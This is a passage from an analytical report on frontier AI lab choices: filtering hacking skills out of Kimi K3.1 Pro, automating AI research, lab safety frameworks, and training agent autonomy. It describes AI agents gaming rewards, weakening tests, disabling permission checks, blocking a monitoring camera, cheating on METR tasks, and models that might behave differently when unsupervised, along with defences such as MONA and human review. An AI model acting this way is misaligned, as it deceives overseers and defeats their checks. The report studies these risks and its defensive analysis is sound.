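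Suppression's advantage over filtering grew with model size. In the smallest models, undoing suppression took three times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering. But even the 2.09 million tokens needed to undo suppression in the largest model are about 0.01% of the text used in its pretraining, so someone with the weights and a suitable collection of documents could easily supply them. On medical questions, suppression's advantage over word-level filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest fine-tuning attacks.

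Filtering looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens until a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, which a model can partly do by learning how such papers are written. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge related to biological threats. Its models were also larger, and the subject it removed was narrower. For a lab, the useful test is how much fine-tuning a model needs before it can help with the particular harm the lab is trying to prevent.

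### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming. Moonshot tried to filter it out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large commercial model released in October 2026. The model is Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, mostly RL. Moonshot found that the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily as training increased. According to the company's explanation, summarised by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, some of the ability came from security material in the general data used in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL, and some came from security tasks in the RL mix. Maier writes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, although a mix that includes security tasks does train closely related skills.

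Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aimed not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

To measure the effect, Moonshot used an internal test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

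Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points. The removal reduced the released model's gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

This fraction depends somewhat on the scale, because percentages compress differences near the top of a test. The same removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. In successes per failure, K3 had about 0.5, the released model 4.3, and the version without the removal 9.5. On a logarithmic scale of these ratios, the removal erased about 27% of the gain. Most of the new hacking ability remained on either scale.

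There are three possible reasons. General coding practice may provide most of what a hacker needs, since a model that can read unfamiliar source code and work out why a program crashes is close to being able to write an attack. The filter may have missed relevant material, because ordinary bug reports and software updates often discuss security flaws. Moonshot also removed the material only after K3's original pretraining, so K3 probably kept what it had learned then. A better filter would catch more of the missed material, and an earlier one would help with the old knowledge. But if general coding is the main cause, Moonshot could reduce K3's hacking ability much further only by accepting a model that is worse at programming.

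To judge how well the removal separated the two abilities, we also need to know how it affected ordinary coding. Moonshot AI reports that the released model scored 61.2% on an internal test of long coding projects, up from 55.95% for K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model clearly remained strong at coding, but Maier gives no coding score for the version trained without the removal, so we can't tell whether the removal weakened coding slightly or not at all.

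Moonshot's stated aim was also more modest than removing the ability entirely. The company reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, and that the removal lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that level to 81%. It also says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A partial reduction can be enough if the goal is to avoid giving attackers a better model than they already have. It gives much less protection against attackers who only need a model that scores 81%, and anyone can fine-tune the published weights on security material to try to recover the lost ability.

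Filtering also makes models less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against other AI systems. A lab that removes all security knowledge may therefore slow down the protective technology that Bostrom wanted to arrive first. It might do better to target the last stage of an attack, writing a working exploit. Moonshot's test measured this ability, which defenders need less often than the ability to find and fix flaws. The lab would have to test whether a model can be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them.

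### Measuring separation

A lab can measure how well it has separated two abilities by comparing the change in the ability it wants to limit with the change in general ability:

1. Before training, choose tests for the target ability, for the useful ability closest to it, and for general ability.
2. Save a copy of the model as a starting point. From that copy, train one version in the usual way and another with the restriction, using the same amount of computation.
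3. Test all three versions with the same tools and number of attempts, and try hard to bring out the target ability.
4. For each test, calculate the share of the gain that the restriction gave up. This is the usual version's score minus the restricted version's score, divided by the usual version's score minus the starting score.
5. Fine-tune the restricted version on the missing material, and separately supply that material in the prompt. Record how much it takes for the ability to return.

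The restriction separates the two abilities well if it removes 80% of the gain in the target ability but only 5% of the gain in general ability. If it removes 30% of both, the lab could have had much the same result by stopping the usual training earlier.

The removal reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking gain by about 17%. If the version without the removal had scored 62% on Moonshot's test of long coding projects, the removal would have reduced the coding gain by 0.8 of 6.05 points, or 13%, and would barely have separated the two abilities. If that version had scored 61.3%, the reduction would have been only 2%. These two scores differ by less than one point, which could easily be chance, so a lab needs repeated runs or a larger set of test questions before it draws a conclusion. When the general gain is very small, the percentage lost becomes unstable, and comparing the raw changes is better.

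Testing the useful ability closest to the targeted one can reveal damage that doesn't show up in a general average. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, unlearning and suppression raised general loss by the same amount, but unlearning raised biology loss almost twice as much as suppression did.

The same method works when a lab wants to add a helpful ability. For example, if the lab adds forecasting tasks to its RL mix, it can compare the resulting model with one trained on the usual mix using the same amount of compute. The lab would hope to find that the first model is better at forecasting but no better at AI research.

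Separation can change with model size, as it did for suppression, so a lab can run the comparison on models of several sizes and check whether the gap is growing or shrinking before relying on the result for a large run. It should also decide beforehand how much reduction it needs. Keeping the model less capable than the best one available might be enough to avoid advancing what attackers can already do. For knowledge that could help someone start a pandemic, the lab might require that the restricted model do no better than its starting point, even after fine-tuning.

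## Deciding how hard to push automated AI research

A lab that builds good programming agents will automate some of its AI research whether or not it aims to. Its managers can still decide how much further to go by choosing whether to train agents specifically for research, give them more of the lab's computing power and let them work with less supervision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, OpenAI set a public goal of having a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028.

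### How agents speed up research

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn faster if its training text came in a different order. Someone has to turn this idea into a precise design, write the code, train small models with and without the change, fix the runs that crash, and work out whether the difference is real. If it is, engineers try the change on larger models and eventually add it to the lab's main training run. Agents can now do much of the work between the idea and the decision to adopt it. The researcher describes the experiment, and an agent writes the code, starts the runs, watches for errors and reports the results, while other agents test other ideas. If the resulting model is better at research than the one that helped build it, the next round of research can go faster.

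OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January 2026 the largest category was writing code for research and infrastructure. By August agents were doing more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny share. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

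Anthropic runs the same test on every new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

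### Where the loop slows down

Speeding up one part of a project doesn't speed up the other parts, which limits the overall gain. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. A hypothetical ten-week project might have four weeks of coding, three weeks of waiting for training runs, and three weeks of deciding what to try and what the results mean. If agents make the coding eight times faster, the project takes six and a half weeks, which is about 1.5 times faster overall. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take six weeks.

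The researcher can also use the time saved to start other projects. In this example, each project used to need seven weeks of the researcher's own work and now needs three and a half, so the researcher could finish twice as many. But the training runs would then need twice as much computing power. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Its computing power had also grown significantly, so OpenAI cannot tell from this count how much of the increase came from agents.

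More computing power can also make the agents better researchers. In *Import AI 468*, Clark describes results on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI system can improve an open-weight model through further training. Locus, a research system from the start-up Intology, scored 44.7% using Claude Opus 5, while Opus 5 without it scored 34.1%. The human baseline was 51.1%. On a version of the test that allows much more computation, Locus scored 51.6% after using more than 4,000 hours of high-end chip time.

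Human judgment is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and the later Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The sample favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

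Anthropic argues that a lack of judgment might not hold agents back much. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. Pachocki similarly sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling, and says progress on them tends to follow access to computing power. If both are right, automation will move the bottleneck from researchers' time to chips, and how a lab divides its computing power will matter more than whom it hires.

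### What OpenAI's measurements can show

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building a "research intern" on time. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI set and defined the goal itself, and also judged whether it had met it.

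By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting eight hours of agent running time as a workday. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 a day of inference, the computation needed to run a model. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. OpenAI valued inference at the prices it charges outside developers.

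These figures measure how much the agents run. An agent can run all day on an experiment that fails or that nobody needed, and a better agent might finish the same task in less time and lower the total. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 3.1 workdays as research output, but OpenAI did not measure output this way. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

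Success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed researchers' requests, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. These interventions could be anything from a quick clarification to substantial help, but in each case the agent did not finish alone. The analysis also covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, which may exclude much of the most open-ended research.

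To find out how much agents have accelerated its research, OpenAI would have to estimate how much progress it would have made without them, which usage figures do not show. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these figures, because the work that agents cannot do will take up more and more of researchers' effort. It still thinks agents are speeding up research meaningfully, and says many of its staff have the same impression.

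### What Anthropic's researchers report

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams about how much AI increased their output. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Some respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Even if each person does four times as much work, the company's models won't necessarily improve four times as fast, because the extra work has to share the same chips.

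Anthropic's counts of code have the same problem. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

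Anthropic was more cautious when it formally assessed Mythos Preview, which its researchers had rated highly. It found that the model had improved faster than the earlier trend, but attributed this to causes other than AI-accelerated research. In the first weeks of internal use, people had claimed large gains from the model, and several of those claims did not hold up. Agents are clearly saving researchers a lot of work, but evidence that they have made models improve much faster is still weak.

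### Why labs press on

OpenAI hopes that a system able to do AI research could also do alignment research, so that safety work would speed up along with the rest of the field. The best evidence for this comes from an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026. Researchers asked a team of Claude agents how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem people will face if models become more capable than humans. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power.

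People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Still, it strongly suggests that agents can make progress on alignment problems when they can score their own attempts. It is less clear that they can help with problems that have no reliable score, such as whether a model will keep its values once it believes nobody is supervising it, which Pachocki considers crucial.

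Pachocki's strongest reason to keep going is defence against other AI. He expects people to need powerful, aligned systems that can secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protective measures. Kahn calls the argument circular, because the proposed answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. It is not circular if other developers would build dangerous systems anyway, but then its strength depends on how much defence would improve with better models. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find flaws in important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the bottleneck has since moved from finding flaws to fixing them. A better model would help most if it could also write and test the fixes, which organisations would still have to install.

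OpenAI also fears falling behind. Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because this is "the only way to remain at the frontier" of AI research. A lab that falls behind has less influence over how others build AI, and may lose access to the models whose risks it most needs to study. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that a rival, Recursive Superintelligence, founded to pursue self-improving AI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. It also reports that OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its own work on recursive self-improvement.

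Any company can use this reason to press on. Pachocki says he is not recommending a great acceleration for the research community as a whole, especially in the short term. *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia that Clark summarises, models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would ruin both. In the model, firms with little trust in each other race until the disaster happens, while rational firms with high trust almost certainly stop. The model assumes that everyone knows how fast the risk grows with progress, but real labs disagree about that.

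Holding back would also delay benefits. OpenAI expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper for people everywhere, and Anthropic expects large gains in science and healthcare. If automated research would bring a treatment forward by two years, some of the harm from a delay would fall on people who need that treatment.

### Why others want labs to hold back

OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. It says it cannot assume that alignment and safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. These statements are unusually strong evidence for caution because they come from a company with a commercial interest in going ahead.

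Self-improvement could also make today's small failures worse. A model that helps build its successor may write the training code, prepare the data and run the safety tests. If it has a subtle flaw, it could pass the flaw on and make the tests less likely to catch it. Anthropic sees a real possibility that rare misbehaviour becomes more frequent and less understood with each generation until people lose control. It also describes a better outcome, in which aligned models solve safety problems that people have not, or are wise enough to stop if they cannot. Anthropic says it is least certain about this part of the future.

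Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, argues that OpenAI's choice to prioritize recursive self-improvement over mathematics research shows that labs can choose which capabilities to develop, and that they are choosing the riskier ones. He would prefer AI that is worse at improving itself and better at mathematics or, preferably, medical research, but he thinks competition pushes labs the other way. He also says that an automated alignment researcher and a self-improving system need very similar abilities, which makes it harder to build only the safer one.

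His alternative depends on whether a model could become much better at medicine or mathematics without becoming much better at AI research. A lab could test this by training one copy of a model on medical research and another on AI research. If the medical copy improved at AI research almost as much as the other copy did, focusing on medicine instead would add little safety. If it improved much less, it would be harder to defend OpenAI's priorities by arguing that all progress leads to RSI anyway.

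### How the labs' positions differ

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all trying to use AI to speed up AI research. "All the leading labs are quite focused on that," Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive until August 2026, said of recursive self-improvement in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He expected research to become clearly faster and wanted safety work to speed up too. According to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, he called in July 2026 for a standards body within the US government to oversee frontier labs, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers.

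DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, has described the industry's trillion-dollar investment in AI as a bet on recursive self-improvement (RSI). The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports that he also admitted today's revenue cannot justify the spending. If investors are counting on self-improvement to earn their money back, a lab that decides to hold back will have to explain why to them as well as to its researchers.

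OpenAI and Anthropic give different conditions for slowing down. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development if it cannot make a system sufficiently safe. This promise requires no agreement with rivals, but OpenAI decides when the condition has been met. Anthropic thinks more time would probably be good for the world, but fears that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. It expects that it would slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly says that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

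### How fast the effects might spread

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because of limits on chips, electricity or what current methods can learn, though Anthropic thinks this is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still choose directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this one. In the third, AI systems build their successors by themselves, and computing power is the main limit on how fast they do it.

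In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and institutions will determine how soon it changes society. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers, where AI does very well, and open-ended ones. That gap would matter for automated research too, because AI would be better at making training code faster, which is easy to check, than at choosing a good research direction, which is open-ended.

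Anthropic partly agrees about the pace. Even a more intelligent AI could not learn in a weekend what a drug does over decades, or make an election happen early. Hospitals, courts and companies would need time to change even if models improved every week. This is a good reason to expect some economic effects to arrive gradually, and to use the time for the institutional reforms Kapoor and colleagues recommend. Slow adoption offers less protection against accidents inside labs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 needed only access to computers, and no institution had to adopt them first.

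### What the safety frameworks require

All three companies treat AI research ability as a potential source of severe risk. The table compares the levels at which their frameworks require or recommend action. The security levels in DeepMind's rows measure how well a lab protects its model weights from theft, with higher levels meant to stop more capable attackers.

| Lab and level | Ability that triggers it | What follows |
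|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher in 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls that meet its High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet its Critical standard |
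| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, and risk reports with outside review |
| DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Security level 3, and a finding of acceptable risk before release or high-risk internal use |
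| DeepMind, automation | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same total cost | The same finding, with security level 4 recommended for the whole field |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines doubling the pace as making two normal years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, training becomes nine times as effective, so doubling the pace would take an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling each researcher's productivity would not necessarily be enough, because research also depends on other inputs, such as chips.

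OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher bar for its Critical level when it relies on the speed of progress, which would have to be about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. By then the lab would already have gone through the rapid change that the safeguards are supposed to prepare it for. The framework therefore includes an earlier sign, a superhuman research agent. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined how such an agent's abilities would differ from the superhuman performance that models already show on narrow tasks.

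None of the frameworks requires a lab to justify its decision to pursue automated research. Each requires safeguards once a model has a given ability or is close to having it. OpenAI could therefore set its 2028 goal without breaking its framework. The goal may bring it close to the Critical level, at which it would have to stop until it had specified adequate safeguards. Under DeepMind's framework, the safeguards on use apply to release and high-risk internal use, but "not further development". High-risk internal use includes automating machine learning research, so DeepMind must review a model that has reached either level before using it for that work, but it can keep training the model in the meantime.

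OpenAI's rule comes closest to limiting the research itself, because it can stop development. The company's handling of cybersecurity, where its framework has the same halt clause, shows how the rule may work in practice. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in that area. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards the company then added, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies and monitoring of everything the model does with tools. OpenAI paused work that did not comply, then released the model. A Critical rating can therefore lead to a short interruption and better protection without ending a line of research.

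According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. For automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models do not have dangerous goals and that neither thieves nor employees could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this standard unconditionally, because pausing while others continue could let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It has made some commitments that apply if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same.

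The thresholds also depend heavily on the labs' own judgment. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, outside organisations tested the model for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. DeepMind uses information about its own research progress to judge whether it has reached its thresholds, since it does not expect anyone else to try much harder to automate AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's daily experience when it decided that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers. It has since found that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing them and had not caused a dramatic acceleration, and it still rated the risk from automated research as low for Claude Mythos 5.1.

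Employees are well placed to notice what a model can't do, but they may be slow to notice gradual acceleration, and their employer has much to lose from a finding that it has crossed the threshold. Outside evaluators could check the same evidence if the lab let them see its research logs and how its models have improved over time.

### Choices between full speed and stopping

A lab can direct its agents' work to alignment first. For example, it could reserve half of its agents' computing time for safety research, or give safety teams access to each new model a month before other researchers. The think tank IFP has proposed that policymakers build the ability to steer in this way, by moving computing power and talent towards safer research automation, society's resilience, and applications of existing AI. A lab could check its own allocation by breaking down agent work by phase, as OpenAI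 has done, and also recording the purpose of each task, so that its leaders could see how much of the agents' work went to safety.

Such a rule is easy to evade by accident, because alignment research often makes models more useful and teams have a reason to label their work as safety. Agents may also favour safety problems that are easy to score. Besides counting computing time, the lab could ask safety researchers to choose the problems in advance and review whether the results answered them. If agents were much better at improving capabilities than at alignment, capabilities would still pull ahead under an equal split, and the lab would also have to slow its capabilities research.

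Managers can also reserve particular roles for people. People stay involved now partly because agents need help, as OpenAI's figures on interventions show. Anthropic's staff have had to correct Claude less and less over the past year, so this kind of involvement will shrink on its own. A lab that wants people to keep control has to choose which decisions they will make even when an agent could make them. Good candidates include approving changes to a successor model's training goals, to the systems that monitor agents, and to the tests used to judge whether a model is safe.

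The main difficulty is that agents can produce more changes than people can review. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, which now has Claude check proposed changes too. Suppose agents produce 400 changes a day and people can properly review 50. If the reviewers try to cover everything, each change gets an eighth of the attention it needs. They could instead fully review the 50 that affect training goals, monitoring and safety tests, and leave the rest to automated checks. The lab would then need a reliable way to identify those 50, and agents should not be able to choose them alone.

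Finally, a lab can wait between building a model and letting it help build the next one. OpenAI did a version of this with Astra, which had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use before most staff could use it as a coding agent. Waiting gives evaluators time to find flaws before the model writes code or produces data for its successor. Waiting helps only if the lab tests the model during that time and is prepared to withhold it if the results are bad.

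The more a new model speeds up research, the more waiting to use it delays the next one. Suppose a lab needs 12 months to build its next model without the current one's help. If the current model doubles the speed of research, the lab needs 6 months with its help from the start, or 7 if it waits two months before using it. If the model makes research five times faster, the lab needs 2.4 months without the wait and 4 with it. The wait makes the project take 17% longer in the first case and 67% longer in the second. A lab would therefore find the rule easiest to adopt while its models add little to research. Keeping it would become harder as the models add more, and by then an undetected flaw could spread through several generations within a year.

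## Deciding how much independence to train into agents

An AI agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. Research agents save the most labour when nobody has to check on them, so labs train them to work unsupervised for long stretches. The same training can teach an agent to keep going when it should stop. Labs have some control over this because they choose the tasks agents practise on and the behaviour that earns a reward.

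### How a model learns to work alone

Training usually starts with long practice tasks. For example, engineers might give the model a large software project with a bug in it, a set of tools, and a program that checks the finished work. One attempt can involve hundreds of actions. If the checker scores only the final result, reinforcement learning reinforces every action in a successful attempt, including any that were useless or harmful. An agent that fixed the bug but switched off a permission check would learn to do both.

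Rewarding final results also strongly favours persistence. If each approach to a problem has an independent 10% chance of working, an agent that tries ten approaches succeeds about 65% of the time. If the tenth approach works by breaking a rule and the checker doesn't notice, the agent earns the same reward as it would for an honest solution.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so agents that work for days keep notes in files or summarise what they have done. Labs also train agents to work in teams, where a coordinator divides up a project and combines the results. If the reward depends on the team's result, agents learn to share information and act on each other's requests. A lab can choose these features separately, for instance by training agents on long tasks but not training them to take instructions from other agents.

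### What a time horizon measures

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures it. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The curve has this form:

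P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would succeed 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. A manager deciding what to delegate therefore needs to know the success rate a time horizon is based on, as well as its length in hours.

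METR warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act by itself, since agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task, because many people could divide the work. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

Measured time horizons grew quickly in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks. By May, METR was labelling all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

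In November, METR published new results from a task set that included much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The article also puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase each year.

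The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 hours or 92. Equal multiples also may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

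METR's original tasks were also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a program could check. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. The November tests included more work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

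Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with the lengths of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison mixes different kinds of tasks, so it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, but it does suggest that a lab should measure its agents on its own work before deciding how long to let them work unsupervised.

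Cheating makes long tasks harder to score. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model exploited faults in the test or used forbidden strategies. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, though it noted that the prompts can affect the rate. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-written summary of an earlier METR report, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

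### Rewarding results or steps

A lab could try to reduce cheating by rewarding the steps an agent takes as well as the result. Researchers first tested this on mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind found that rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers as rewarding steps, with less labelling. But models needed feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback, to reason correctly. The best system made reasoning errors in 3.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, down from 14.0% for the previous best.

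In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps to train a model that picks the best of many attempted solutions. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers. Rewarding steps can therefore improve results as well as make them easier to check.

A mathematical step is usually right or wrong regardless of what follows, but an agent's action can look harmless and still be part of a bad plan, such as weakening a test so that poor work will pass it later. *MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a way to discourage such plans. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, meaning that the training is short-sighted but the overseer looks ahead.

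Ordinary RL gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it, while MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and for the overseer's judgment of how useful it is likely to be. So if an early action makes later cheating possible, the reward from cheating does not reinforce it. The overseer has to avoid approving the early action, but does not have to detect the cheating.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary RL rewarded the model when the program passed those tests, so it learned to write tests that were too easy. If its code passes strict tests 60% of the time and lenient tests 95% of the time, ordinary RL favours lenient tests. Under MONA, an overseer might rate the strict tests 0.8 and the lenient ones 0.3, so the model would learn to write strict tests even though its code passed less often.

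The researchers also tested MONA on loan decisions, where ordinary RL taught a model to pass on information about an applicant's nationality that it was supposed to leave out. In a third experiment, a simulated agent moved boxes on a grid in view of a camera. Ordinary RL taught the agent to block the camera and collect more reward than its designers intended. MONA prevented the multi-step cheating in all three settings.

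MONA gives up some of RL's ability to find good plans that no overseer would have thought of. If an odd-looking first action would lead to a better result, MONA reinforces it only if the overseer recognises its value. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. This matters for long-running agents, because the experiments with language models had only two steps. Dividing a week of work into small steps would require a huge number of reliable judgments, while large steps would give agents more room to cheat within each one. A sensible larger test would lengthen the tasks gradually and record how much ability agents lose under MONA and how much cheating it prevents.

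### Teaching agents to stop, ask and stay within limits

Agents also need a reason to stop when they cannot finish a task honestly. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for completing a task and 0 otherwise. If the task is impossible, the agent gets 0 for saying so, but it averages 0.2 points by cheating if the cheating goes undetected 20% of the time.

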